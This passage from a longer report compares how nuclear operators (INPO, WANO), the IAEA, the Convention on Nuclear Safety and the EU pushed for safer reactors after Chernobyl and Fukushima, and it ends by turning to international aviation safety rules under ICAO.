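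Commercial incentives probably explain more of the later gains. In 1988 California's regulator fixed the price of electricity from the Diablo Canyon plant well above its running costs, so the owner earned more by keeping it running. Other states adopted similar schemes, and wholesale electricity markets later created the same incentive. Companies that ran their plants well also took over others, and the number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by the time Taylor and Wolak wrote. INPO's index of plant performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004, at least 15 years after INPO was founded but while ownership and markets were changing.

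New equipment helped too. After INPO began inspecting the care of steam generators in 1996, leaks became less of a problem, but INPO gives part of the credit to companies that had replaced the generators. France, where plants shared standard designs, reached high efficiency well before the United States.

Taylor and Wolak still regard INPO as a major cause, and the early fall in outages makes that plausible, though nobody has measured the size of INPO's effect. They also point out that the commercial motive can work against safety. Running a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour, and in the summer of 2011 the price of electricity in Texas reached $3,000. At such prices an owner may be tempted to delay shutting down a reactor whose safety is in doubt.

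### From Chernobyl to the Moscow charter

Soviet operators did not reliably tell one another even about accidents. In November 1975, fuel overheated and broke up in Unit 1 of the Leningrad plant, a reactor of the same type as those at Chernobyl. Different ministries ran the two plants, and the authorities treated the accident as secret. The crews at Chernobyl never received a proper account of it.

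In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Soviet Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly raise its power. This time the designers did write to the other plants. They promised to modify the rods but did not do so before 1986, and the plants did not adopt the precautions the designers recommended. When the crew at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button on 26 April 1986, the rods most likely set off the final surge in power. The IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety described both earlier warnings in its 1992 report on the accident.

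State secrecy and divided responsibility were enough to cause this failure. Commercial rivalry cannot explain it, because the plants all belonged to the same state. An association of operators could at least let a plant's managers hear from other plants without going through a ministry.

In October 1987, utility leaders from many countries met in Paris and agreed to create the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). A committee under Lord Marshall, chairman of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, worked out the details. On 15 May 1989, nearly all of the world's 150 nuclear operating authorities, from 31 countries, gathered in Moscow to sign WANO's charter, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*. Marshall told them, "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us". According to the same report, WANO aimed to prevent accidents and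 improve the industry's public image. Chemical producers adopted similar aims in the same decade, with mixed results.

WANO set up regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo and a small coordinating office in London. The Atlanta centre worked closely with INPO, while the Moscow centre mainly served plants with Soviet-designed reactors. This arrangement gave Soviet operators a centre of their own instead of making them pupils of an American institute. It also made the association's standards depend on how demanding each centre was.

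WANO's early exchange visits covered every Soviet plant and let crews see each other at work. American crews practised for emergencies on full-scale simulators. Soviet plants had very few of these, and a visitor could see in an afternoon how a crew used one. Western operators learned how Soviet reactors were actually run. The visits show that operators were willing to let each other in, but they are weaker evidence that anyone changed what they did at home.

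### One WANO review from invitation to follow-up

According to WANO's own history, it sent its first review team in 1992 to Paks, a Hungarian plant with Soviet-designed reactors. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) describes the procedure as it stood a decade later, drawing on WANO's documents and meetings with its staff.

The plant asked for the review, and WANO treated the station manager as its customer. WANO's staff visited in advance, and the plant prepared an information package for each team member. The team had a leader, who usually had an assistant, and two reviewers for each subject, such as maintenance or radiation protection. The reviewers came from other nuclear plants, often abroad, and were paid only their expenses. They needed a common language, because working through interpreters was slow.

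The team spent the first of its three weeks on training and getting to know the plant. In the second, the reviewers watched work and wrote down facts, avoiding opinions and criticism of individuals. They met every evening or morning to discuss what they had seen, and colleagues challenged each observation by asking "So what?" A reviewer who disliked a practice only because his own plant did things differently had to explain why it was unsafe. Team members also met plant representatives every day to check their facts.

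In the third week the team grouped its observations into findings and drafted the report. The team leader finished it three to five weeks later and presented it to the station manager and the company's chief executive. The leader usually returned after a year or a year and a half to see what the plant had done in response.

The weak point was follow-up, which remained the plant's responsibility. Wahlström and colleagues reported that the same findings tended to recur. They suggested that the findings might be too abstract to help with daily work, that they might reflect dilemmas with no good solution, or that staff might have too much else to do. WANO's staff confirmed the problem but had no clear answer. Many people at the plants also saw a review as one more burden.

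### What did not transfer

INPO's authority depended on its setting in the United States, which WANO could not reproduce.

| | INPO in 2007 | WANO in the early 2000s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal setting | One country, one nuclear law | About 30 countries |
| Full visits | About every two years | Half of all plants had hosted one by early 2000 |
| How a visit began | Obligation of membership | Request from the plant |
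| Insurance | A common insurer read the reports | No common insurer |
| Regulator | The NRC, which could close a plant | Strong in some countries, weak in others |

A chief executive in Pennsylvania who ignored INPO risked higher insurance premiums, a visit to his board and the attention of the NRC, while a plant manager who ignored WANO often risked only an awkward follow-up visit. Wahlström and colleagues advised WANO to avoid anything that people might interpret as a ranking of the world's plants, although ranking was what made INPO's chief executives so uncomfortable.

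WANO's voting rules also limited companies' direct involvement. At first each country had only one ordinary voting member, however many companies ran reactors there. In February 2010 the members voted to let any owner or operator of a plant join, and to put more chief executives on the governing board, including the most influential one from each region, as World Nuclear News reported. They also wanted an independent review of every new reactor before it started up. WANO had first carried out such reviews in 2003, at two plants in Ukraine. These changes brought WANO closer to INPO's model a year before the accident at Fukushima, but they could not give WANO the insurer or regulator it lacked.

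### Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, had a record of deceiving inspectors. In 2000 a man who had inspected its reactors for General Electric told the Japanese government that the company had hidden damage. In August 2002 the regulator revealed that TEPCO had falsified inspection records since the 1980s, including records of cracks in reactor parts. The chairman and the president resigned, and by April 2003 TEPCO had temporarily shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

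A whistleblower exposed this fraud, although WANO had been running peer reviews for a decade. Peer review is poorly suited to detecting fraud. Reviewers stay for a few weeks, read records that the host gives them, and assume that the host wants to know its weaknesses. Japan's regulator was a poor substitute for the NRC, since it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power and had taken two years to act on the whistleblower's tip.

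TEPCO also had warnings about tsunamis. In 2002 a government panel of seismologists concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used that assessment to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where the reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. Executives asked a civil engineering society to study the question further and did not build new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the regulator its estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

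How culpable this was is still disputed, because many seismologists doubted the 2002 assessment, and in 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives. Even so, protecting the emergency generators against flooding would have cost little compared with the accident. Operators had also had a warning from abroad in December 1999, when a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. The French utility then raised the plant's flood defences.

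WANO's reviewers were unlikely to press the point, because they did not yet look at design or siting. A team could have found the crews at Fukushima Daiichi well trained and the maintenance in good order without addressing the placement of the generators in the basement. A team visiting the plant would also have missed the decision to wait for another study, which was made at headquarters.

### The reforms of 2011

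After the accident, WANO set up a commission of 14 chief executives and senior managers from 12 countries, led by Tom Mitchell of Ontario Power Generation. WANO's members adopted the commission's proposals at a meeting in Shenzhen, China, in October 2011. They agreed to widen the reviews to cover emergency preparedness, severe accidents and some aspects of design, hold them more often, coordinate their response to accidents, and make WANO more visible to the public.

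The change in review frequency was carried out most clearly. WANO now aims to review each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two. American plants had previously hosted a WANO review about every six years, with INPO's own evaluations in between. WANO has also been working out which other bodies' reviews it can count as equivalent to its own, including those of the IAEA and of the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, which Japanese utilities founded in 2012. Accepting these reviews avoids duplicate visits but makes the result depend on how strict the other body is.

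WANO's teams also review company headquarters to examine how decisions made there affect safety at the plants. These reviews address what went wrong at TEPCO more directly than extra control room visits would. In 2013 WANO strengthened its London office and gave its head the title of chief executive, to give the office more say over the regions.

The reform did least to increase WANO's visibility. In 2025 Mitchell handed the chairmanship to José Gago, a Spanish utility executive who did not expect the association to raise its low profile, as both men explained in World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*. Outsiders can therefore learn that WANO visits plants more often than before, but not whether a given plant fixed the problems the last team found.

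### Continuous monitoring and the Shanghai centre

A plant can get worse in the four years between visits, so the associations have begun to monitor plants during that time. INPO, which started first, collects data from its members on equipment, power output and events, and sorts the plants into four categories by how much attention they need. Just under 70 per cent were in the category needing the least in January 2026, and INPO wants 90 per cent there by 2030, its executive Jeff Place said in an interview with Gallier, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Place said INPO is helping WANO build a similar system because poor performance anywhere in the world could harm the plants that INPO looks after.

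By the end of 2025, WANO was using its version at more than 400 reactors, as Dalton reported in *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends* (2026). WANO receives about 60 indicators from each reactor every quarter, such as whether the maintenance backlog is growing. It chose them by using machine learning to search more than 1,000 old review reports for signs that had come before serious problems, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. If the indicators begin to worsen, WANO can offer help before the next visit.

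The members wanted this partly for business reasons. WANO's previous chief executive, Ingemar Engkvist, said in NucNet's *CEO Outlines Vision As Association Moves To Address Specific Gaps In Excellence* (2022) that members hoped better performance would help them extend the lives of old plants and justify new ones. These reasons may also keep them supplying data. The system is too new to judge by its results, and it relies on data from the operators themselves. It should detect gradual neglect of maintenance at a plant, but it would probably have missed TEPCO's false records and the estimate the company set aside.

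The growth of nuclear power in Asia has also led WANO to expand in China. In 2019 its members voted to set up a branch office and then a support centre in Shanghai, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The third and last stage of the plan is a full regional centre, which would be WANO's fifth. By February 2026 the office had become a support centre. WANO's *Shanghai Office* lists 68 staff, compared with 130 at the Tokyo centre, and INPO has assigned one of its people to Shanghai.

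TEPCO co-hosted WANO's general meeting in Tokyo in September 2026, and China National Nuclear Corporation will host the next one in Shanghai in 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026). WANO's Moscow centre remains open, though several utilities moved from it to the Paris centre because of the war in Ukraine.

### Does secrecy protect safety or bad operators?

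People who live near a reactor bear some of the risk but cannot find out its grade. In the 1980s the Critical Mass Energy Project, a US campaign group linked to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, tried to change this by asking the NRC to release incident reports that INPO had given it in confidence. After years of litigation, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could keep the reports secret. The judges reasoned that companies would stop volunteering such information if the government published it.

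The campaigners had a serious point, because a company that knows its failings will stay private has less reason to fix them, especially if the repair is expensive. The public also has to trust operators to be hard on each other even though they share an interest in the industry's reputation. TEPCO's false records show how long an operator can hide damage when few outsiders can look.

WANO's leaders reply that operators will speak openly only if nobody repeats what they say. INPO's early reports are the best evidence for this, since they were bland when the whole industry could read them and became franker when only the owner could. Wahlström and colleagues found a similar contrast between WANO's reviews and those of the IAEA, whose reports tended to be diplomatic because the results often became public. They thought publication might help public trust but would make the reviews less useful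 for learning.

This evidence is fairly convincing about what reviewers are willing to write, but it is much less informative about whether plants act on a frank report. The same findings kept recurring in WANO's reviews, which suggests that many plants did not act on them.

In the United States, the public cannot read INPO's evaluations, but the insurer does, and INPO encourages plants to let the NRC read them on site. Both the insurer and the NRC can penalize a bad operator. If INPO learns of a defect that the law requires a company to report, it must make sure that somebody reports it. William Reilly, who co-chaired the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, praised INPO in 2010 as a complement to government regulation and not a replacement for it. The case for confidentiality is therefore strongest where a capable regulator can inspect the plant itself, and much weaker in a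 country like Japan before 2011.

WANO could publish a few facts about each plant instead of a full report, such as whether it hosted its last review on time and whether the follow-up team found the agreed repairs finished. That would put some pressure on plants that fall behind without exposing what individual operators told reviewers. But plants might then press the follow-up team for a favourable verdict, as chief executives once pressed INPO for gentler reports.

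## Government commitments and outside pressure on nuclear safety

Confidential review among operators works best where a strong regulator can step in, and only a government can create one. Governments have tried to improve each other's regulators and plants mainly by persuasion, working through the IAEA to write common standards, send each other reviewers and answer each other's questions. In eastern Europe after 1989, Western governments added two other methods, money and the prospect of EU membership, so the reactors there allow a rough comparison of all three.

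### How the IAEA writes a standard

A standard starts as an outline of what it should cover and why. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2026), for instance, proposes a full revision of the agency's 2016 requirements for reactor design and names six expert groups to review it. National authorities then comment on the drafts. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation posts drafts on its website, gathers comments and passes these on through committee members.

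The draft then goes to the Commission on Safety Standards. Governments nominate its members, who are senior regulatory officials, and the IAEA's director general appoints them for four years, according to the IAEA's *Terms of Reference Commission on Safety Standards*. Once the commission has cleared a guide, the director general can issue it. The 35-member Board of Governors must also approve fundamentals and requirements. Requirements use the word "shall" and guides use "should". The agency adopted this single procedure because separate procedures for different subjects had produced publications that did not fit together, according to Tokai University's overview.

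Tonhauser (2009), writing as head of the IAEA's nuclear law section, describes the agency's expert committees in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting*. The committees decide by consensus and work only in English and without lawyers. At first the agency's leadership picked members for their technical competence. Later it invited every member state to nominate someone, hoping that more states would then follow the standards. That hope is sensible, because a regulator who helped write a text will find it harder to dismiss at home. But consensus also lets a reluctant government weaken a draft, and each government pays for its own committee members, which favours rich countries with large nuclear programmes.

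The IAEA's statute requires states to apply the agency's safety standards only in work that it assists, but other rules can make the standards binding. ICAO and the International Maritime Organization, for example, have built the IAEA's regulations for transporting radioactive material into their own rules on dangerous goods. An airline carrying medical isotopes therefore has to follow them, but no comparable rule covers reactors.

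Tonhauser thinks voluntary instruments sometimes do better than treaties. Between 2003 and 2009, 94 states promised to follow a code of conduct on radioactive sources, while only ten joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the convention had been open for signature since 1994, and 53 parties already owed a report for its 2002 meeting, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Safety* (2010). Almost every country also has radioactive sources in its hospitals, whereas few have reactors.

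### Reviews of plants and regulators

The IAEA checks conduct more directly through review missions, which a government has to request. The Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) that visits a power plant has a leader and deputy from the agency and one reviewer for each subject, usually from a plant in another country (World Nuclear News, *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*). The method resembles a WANO review, and the two organisations take part in each other's visits. But an OSART team compares the plant with published IAEA standards, and the agency often publishes the report.

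The reviewers give the plant recommendations and suggestions. Under the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022), a team makes a follow-up visit, usually 18 months later, and grades the response to each one as "resolved", "satisfactory progress" or "insufficient progress".

The IAEA analysed 35 follow-up missions from 2012 to 2018 and reported that over 95 per cent of the findings had earned one of the two better grades by the follow-up. That is a good response rate for voluntary advice, and it compares well with the recurring findings that troubled WANO. But it doesn't measure accident risk, because it counts every finding equally. Suppose a team makes 20 recommendations, and the plant rewrites 19 procedures but postpones moving its emergency generators out of the basement. The plant scores 95 per cent, although the generators may matter more than the other 19 items combined.

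The percentage also leaves out dangers the team missed, and it counts unfinished work as success if the work is going well. Plants that invite a team and then invite it back are probably keener to improve than most. The agency says that OSART missions are not meant to judge a plant's overall safety performance.

Some countries have hosted far more OSART missions than others. GAO found that by the end of 2009, France had hosted 21 and Ukraine 14. The United States had hosted six for its 104 reactors, Japan five for its 54, and India none for its 18.

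The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) sends a team to compare a country's nuclear laws and its regulator's work with IAEA safety standards and to report recommendations, suggestions and examples of good practice. A full mission covers ten core subjects. The host can exclude a facility or activity, but the IAEA expects it to justify the exclusion. When the United States hosted its first mission in 2010, 20 experts spent two weeks at the NRC and at two power plants. They made two recommendations and 20 suggestions, and praised 25 good practices.

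An IRRS team visited Japan in 2007 and judged the nuclear regulator effectively independent of the agency that promoted nuclear power. It suggested only that the law could make this independence clearer. Four years later, the Fukushima accident exposed how close the regulator was to the industry. A foreign team can read the law and interview officials, but in two weeks it will struggle to find out whether those officials dare to contradict a utility.

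Missions are no longer purely voluntary in the European Union. EU law requires each member state to have its regulatory system peer reviewed every ten years, and the IRRS has become the usual way to comply, according to NucNet's *The Key Role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service*. Governments can still choose their reviewers.

### One cycle of the Convention on Nuclear Safety

During negotiations over the Convention on Nuclear Safety in the early 1990s, most governments with reactors opposed international enforcement. A few countries without reactors, whose neighbors had them, supported binding technical standards. The majority prevailed, and officials told GAO that the resulting treaty was meant to attract as many members as possible, especially the countries with risky Soviet-designed reactors, and then to improve their safety through general principles and regular questioning.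 It came into force in October 1996.

Each party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety goes through the same cycle every three years. The most recent cycle ended in Vienna in April 2026, and the contracting parties' *Summary Report* (2026) gives its dates and numbers.

Each party had to submit a national report by 1 September 2025 describing how it was meeting its obligations. Of the 98 parties, 13 sent no report and another 11, including China, sent theirs late. The NRC and INPO completed the American manuscript in August 2025, and the NRC published the final version, *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, in May 2026.

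The parties then had until mid-December to submit written questions about each other's reports, and until mid-March to reply. They asked 5,481 questions and answered all but 79. However, 33 parties asked none. Most of those have no reactors and few specialists to spare, so a fairly small group of countries asks most of the questions.

The organisers divided the 87 parties at the meeting into seven groups, each containing countries with large, small and no nuclear programmes. Each party presented its report to its group, answered further questions and received a review that the whole group had to agree by consensus. Since the party under review belongs to the group, it can presumably refuse to accept harsh wording.

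The groups identified 164 challenges, 22 good practices and 207 "areas of good performance", and made 57 suggestions. The public summary lists these totals and some common problems, such as ageing workforces and extreme weather, but not which countries have them. A country can publish its own result. The Swiss regulator, ENSI (2026), reported four areas of good performance and one challenge, which was keeping enough technical experts in the long term.

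The parties admitted that the groups had still judged by different criteria, despite new checklists meant to prevent this. They also noted, as at earlier meetings, that too many members were participating only partially. They have made some progress on openness. Only 12 national reports were on the IAEA's public website at the time of the meeting, but the agency will now post each of the others 90 days after the meeting unless the country that wrote it objects.

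The war in Ukraine tested whether hostile states could still go through this procedure together. Russian forces have taken control of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, and the *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) says this prevents Ukrainian authorities from regulating it. Some parties disputed how the plant should appear in the reporting, and the meeting's president put their statements in a separate document. The parties then adopted the common summary, and Russia, South Korea and China gave the presentations at a session on strengthening regulators. The next meeting is due in April 2029.

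### What the parties think of the convention

Between October and December 2009, GAO sent 64 parties a questionnaire asking whether the convention worked, and 32 replied. Nearly all who replied called the convention very or somewhat useful for safety at home and worldwide, and the countries that said so operated 404 of the world's 437 reactors. They most valued the obligations to set up an independent regulator with a proper legal basis and to write the national report.

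The answers about candour were more mixed. In GAO's detailed results, 13 respondents rated peer review "very effective" at encouraging countries to describe and acknowledge their problems, 17 rated it "somewhat effective" and two did not know. Ten rated it "very effective" at producing enough technical detail to understand a particular safety concern, ten "somewhat effective" and ten neither effective nor ineffective. About two-thirds opposed letting the public watch the review meetings.

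Half the countries said a lack of resources had restricted their attendance at review meetings, and more than three-quarters could not send someone to every country group. The groups meet at the same time, so a small delegation hears only part of the discussion.

These are the opinions of officials who take part in the procedure, so they are likely to favor it. Half the parties did not reply, although GAO found them similar to the others in region, number of reactors and reactor type. A few specific claims from GAO's interviews are more useful. Representatives of China and Pakistan said the convention had influenced their governments to make their nuclear regulators more independent and effective. Russian officials said that contacts at review meetings had led Russia and Finland to develop a system for communication between their plant operators. GAO did not check how much of this change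 would have happened anyway.

Half the respondents also said the lack of performance measures made the convention less useful. A country could report on its efforts every three years without anyone being able to tell whether its plants had become safer. The United States proposed adding such measures in 2011, but the meeting took place weeks after Fukushima and ran out of time. According to GAO, another country tried in 2012 but failed to win consensus, and the idea did not reach the agenda in 2014. Operators already shared similar figures through WANO, so the obstacle was more political than technical.

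### The Swiss amendment

Fukushima led to one serious attempt to strengthen the convention. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a new paragraph on design and construction. New plants would have to aim at preventing accidents and, if one happened, at "avoiding releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination". The same objectives would be used to identify and carry out improvements at existing plants. This was the expensive part, because many reactors dated from the 1970s and 1980s.

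In *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015), diplomats said that two-thirds of the parties voting in 2014 agreed to hold a diplomatic conference on the proposed amendment, but Russia and the United States opposed the amendment. The two countries took the same position even though they were in open conflict over Crimea at the time.

The opponents argued that national parliaments would take years to ratify an amendment, and American officials said the effort would distract from getting all members to take part. Opponents also argued that countries already reluctant to face peer review might withdraw further. elEconomista's *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear safety step* quotes a European diplomat who described the objection as "a matter of national sovereignty". Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, thought many governments were simply afraid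 of the cost of refitting old plants.

The objection about ratification has some merit. An amendment would have bound only the states that ratified it, and Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the conference and now heads the IAEA, warned against a "two tiered" system. The strictest rule would probably have applied to the countries that needed it least. EU members had already accepted a similar objective in binding EU law in July 2014, so the amendment would have required little more of them.

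Grossi's compromise was the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which all the parties at the conference adopted on 9 February 2015. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) contains the declaration's three principles. First, new plants should meet an objective much like the Swiss one. Second, operators of existing plants should undergo regular safety assessments and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time. Third, national rules should take IAEA standards into account. The parties accepted these principles only "as appropriate", and a state can ignore them without breaking international law.

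Wanner called the result "a success for nuclear safety worldwide" in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, he also said that without the support of the major nuclear countries, the goal of improving safety worldwide had not been achieved.

The second verdict seems closer to the truth, though the declaration did change what countries report. Each national report must now include an overview of planned improvements to existing plants, so other countries can ask what happened to them. The parties reaffirmed the principles in 2026, which keeps the improvements under discussion, but a government can still answer that one was not reasonably practicable.

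### Loviisa

Finland had obtained safer Soviet reactors decades earlier without any treaty. Around 1970, partly under political pressure from Moscow, the state power company Imatran Voima ordered two Soviet reactors for Loviisa, on the south coast. They were VVER-440s, pressurised water reactors that each produce about 440 megawatts of electricity. The Soviet Union was then building this type without a full containment building and with little provision for cooling the core if a large pipe broke.

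Finnish regulators would not license that. They required a containment and emergency cooling of Western standard, so the company used Soviet reactors, bought much of the control equipment from Siemens in West Germany, and based the containment on a design by the American firm Westinghouse. People in the industry called the result "Eastinghouse". The containment uses large baskets of ice to condense the steam from a broken pipe, which keeps the pressure down and allows a lighter building. The first unit entered commercial operation in 1977 and the second in 1981.

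Finland succeeded because it was the customer and its regulator could refuse a licence. The Soviet supplier had to accept the conditions or lose a prestigious export to a Western market. The practice hardly spread. No other operating VVER-440 has a full containment of this kind, because the Soviet Union did not adopt the Finnish requirement at home and its allies were in no position to demand it. Loviisa still runs and is licensed until 2050. It hosted an OSART mission in March 2018.

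### Soviet-designed reactors after 1989

When the communist governments fell, Western experts could inspect the reactors further east. They worried most about the RBMK, the Chernobyl type, and the first-generation VVER-440, which Finland had refused to build unmodified. They thought newer VVERs were worth upgrading because these had better emergency cooling and the largest had full containments.

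The Soviet Union had already made changes to the RBMKs on its own after Chernobyl. It used more highly enriched fuel, added material that absorbs neutrons and made the control rods work faster. These changes made a repeat of the accident much less likely, but the reactors still had no containment.

At their 1992 Munich summit, the G7 leaders agreed on an aid programme for countries with Soviet-designed reactors. It would pay for urgent repairs, better operation and stronger regulators while those countries looked for ways to replace their less safe plants. Western governments pressed for early closure of the RBMKs and the oldest VVERs. The United States and 20 other countries and organisations contributed $1.9 billion to safety at Soviet-designed reactors, according to GAO. The United States spent more than $770 million between the Chernobyl accident and 2010. The US Department of Energy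 paid mostly for equipment, and the NRC trained and advised the regulators.

Donors also offered money for reactor closures. In 1993 they set up a fund at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which gave Bulgaria and Lithuania grants for urgent safety work in return for promises to limit how long their oldest reactors would run. Bulgaria agreed to close four units at its Kozloduy plant in the late 1990s if it had other sources of power by then, but it accepted the equipment funded by the grants and kept the reactors running.

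### The price of joining the EU

The EU had a stronger offer. In 1999 it was deciding which countries could start negotiations on membership, and the European Commission made acceptable closure dates a condition. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria all committed themselves before the end of that year. They eventually closed all eight of the reactors in question:

| Plant | Reactors | Closed | Country joined the EU |
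| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignalina, Lithuania | Two RBMKs | End of 2004 and end of 2009 | May 2004 |
| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | Two first-generation VVER-440s | End of 2006 and end of 2008 | May 2004 |
| Kozloduy 1–4, Bulgaria | Four first-generation VVER-440s | Two at the end of 2002, two at the end of 2006 | January 2007 |

The four Bulgarian reactors closed before Bulgaria joined the EU, the last two by one day. Lithuania and Slovakia shut theirs after joining, when the EU could no longer refuse them membership. They did so because their accession treaty set the closure dates, and operating the reactors past those dates would have broken EU law.

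Lithuania and Slovakia did not find it easy to keep their promises to close reactors. Ignalina supplied about 70 per cent of Lithuania's electricity. In a 2008 referendum, a large majority voted to keep its second reactor running, but turnout was too low for the result to count. In January 2009, days after Slovakia had closed its second Bohunice reactor, a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off Slovakia's gas. The Slovak government announced that it would restart the reactor, but the European Commission objected, and the plan lapsed when the gas returned.

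The EU paid for much of the dismantling and for some replacement energy. The European Court of Auditors put EU support for the three countries at 3.8 billion euros from 1999 to 2020, and estimated that dismantling alone would cost at least 5.7 billion euros. In 2026 Lithuania reported to the Convention on Nuclear Safety for the first time as a country without an operating nuclear installation, according to its regulator, VATESI (*Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 2026).

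Newer reactors stayed in service. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia kept their second-generation VVER-440s running and improved them, largely at their own expense. The Czechs finished two larger VVERs at Temelín with control systems and fuel from Westinghouse. Bulgaria modernised its two youngest units at Kozloduy with the help of an EU loan of 212.5 million euros.

The EU decided which reactors had to close based on their design, even where owners had spent heavily on improvements. Slovakia had rebuilt much of Bohunice V1's safety equipment in the 1990s. Bulgaria had upgraded Kozloduy 3 and 4, and an IAEA mission in 2002 assessed the work favourably. Many Bulgarians concluded that the EU was punishing them for political reasons. The EU could reply that neither country had added a full containment, which was the main weakness, and that reopening one case would have encouraged other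 countries to try to reopen theirs. Still, an applicant in a weak bargaining position has little chance to show that an old reactor has become safe enough.

### Common reference levels for Europe

The candidates also complained that Western regulators were judging them by standards that Western countries had never agreed on among themselves. The heads of Western Europe's nuclear regulators had founded the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) in 1999, and one of its first jobs was to assess the candidates' reactors. Its members then began to compare their own rules, and regulators from the new member states joined them.

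In 2006 WENRA published about 300 "reference levels" for existing reactors, based on IAEA standards and the better national practices. A reference level might require an operator to review the safety of each plant at least every ten years. Each regulator compared its national rules and plants with the list, and colleagues from other countries challenged its assessment. Each regulator then drew up a plan to close the gaps by 2010. WENRA revised the list in 2014 to include lessons from Fukushima.

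The reference levels have no legal force of their own, but they were more likely than most voluntary standards to change plants, because the people who agreed on them could write them into national rules and enforce those rules. These people also dealt with a small number of specific requirements and had to answer to the same colleagues again, whereas a country group in Vienna has a few hours to cover an entire national programme.

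### Persuasion, money or membership

It is hard to credit the Convention on Nuclear Safety with closing any reactor, and EU officials told GAO that nobody had ever intended it to do so. Persuasion has plausibly changed habits and institutions, for example by making regulators in China and Pakistan more independent and by leading plants to carry out thousands of recommendations from visiting teams.

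Aid was effective in providing equipment and training, which governments wanted anyway, but much less effective in getting reactors closed. Russia accepted Western aid and was still running 11 RBMKs in 2010. Its regulators told GAO that the upgrades were adequate. Russia closed four of the reactors between 2018 and 2024, after extending their working lives well beyond the original 30 years. Armenia shut its Metsamor plant after an earthquake in 1988 but reopened one first-generation VVER there in 1995, when a blockade had left the country desperately short of electricity. It later refused an EU offer of about 100 million euros towards closing the plant permanently, because the money would not have replaced the power.

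Neither country could expect to join the EU in return, which suggests that membership made the difference in Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria. But those three also received far more money than Armenia was offered, and better connections to their neighbours' electricity grids. The prospect of membership probably would not have been enough without the compensation, at least in Lithuania.

Chernobyl is the main exception. Its other three reactors kept running after the 1986 accident. In 1995 Ukraine, which had no offer of membership either, promised the G7 and the European Commission that it would close the plant by 2000 in return for help with new energy projects and the ruined fourth unit. It did so on 15 December 2000. By then a fire had permanently disabled one reactor and Ukraine had retired another, so it was giving up only one working reactor at a notorious plant.

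## Airline safety through international rules, audits and bans

The EU could offer membership only once in exchange for closing a reactor, but an airline needs permission from every country it serves for as long as it flies there. A government can restrict that permission when it doubts the airline's safety. ICAO's standards give governments a common measure for judging foreign airlines.

### Making a rule and departing from it

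In March 2014 Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared with 239 people on board, and searchers did not know which part of the Indian Ocean to look in. ICAO called a special meeting on aircraft tracking two months later. A conference of its member states backed a new rule in February 2015, and the Council adopted it that November, giving states and airlines three years to comply. Since November 2018, airlines have had to track large passenger aircraft at least every 15 minutes over oceans where air traffic controllers receive their positions less often.

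States, regional bodies and the industry can propose ICAO standards, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the final draft of a standard includes an assessment of its likely impact. The ICAO Council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. Article 38 of the Chicago Convention gives a state 60 days to report that its own rules or practices differ from an amended standard, and ICAO then tells the other states.

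National rules that differ from an ICAO standard can be stricter as well as weaker. In November 2006 ICAO raised the age limit for airline pilots on international flights from 60 to 65. The United States kept the limit at 60 for its own airline pilots for another year, but let in foreign pilots who met the new limit.

Article 33 obliges states to recognise each other's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if the rules behind them at least match ICAO's minimum. A government that reports a weaker rule gives others grounds to refuse its crews and aircraft, which is a good reason not to report it. Even an honest government may not know what to report. ICAO conceded in a working paper that its documents needed to be clearer about what counts as a difference. The filings are therefore a poor guide to what states do, and several organisations have started to check for themselves.

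### The Soviet Union joins in 1970

Six Soviet delegates travelling to the Chicago conference of 1944 turned back at Winnipeg. The official reason, Time reported that year, was that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland had been invited. Moscow regarded all three governments as hostile, but it probably cared more about keeping foreign aircraft out of Soviet airspace, since the United States wanted the conference to open the world's air routes. The finished convention, however, confirmed each state's control of its own airspace and left most routes to separate agreements, so the Soviet Union could have joined without opening its airspace.

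The Soviet Union stayed out of the 1944 Chicago Convention for 26 years. Its state airline, Aeroflot, flew abroad under agreements with individual countries, and in 1968 it began a service between Moscow and New York. The Soviet government deposited its adherence to the convention in Washington on 15 October 1970, according to the United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1971).

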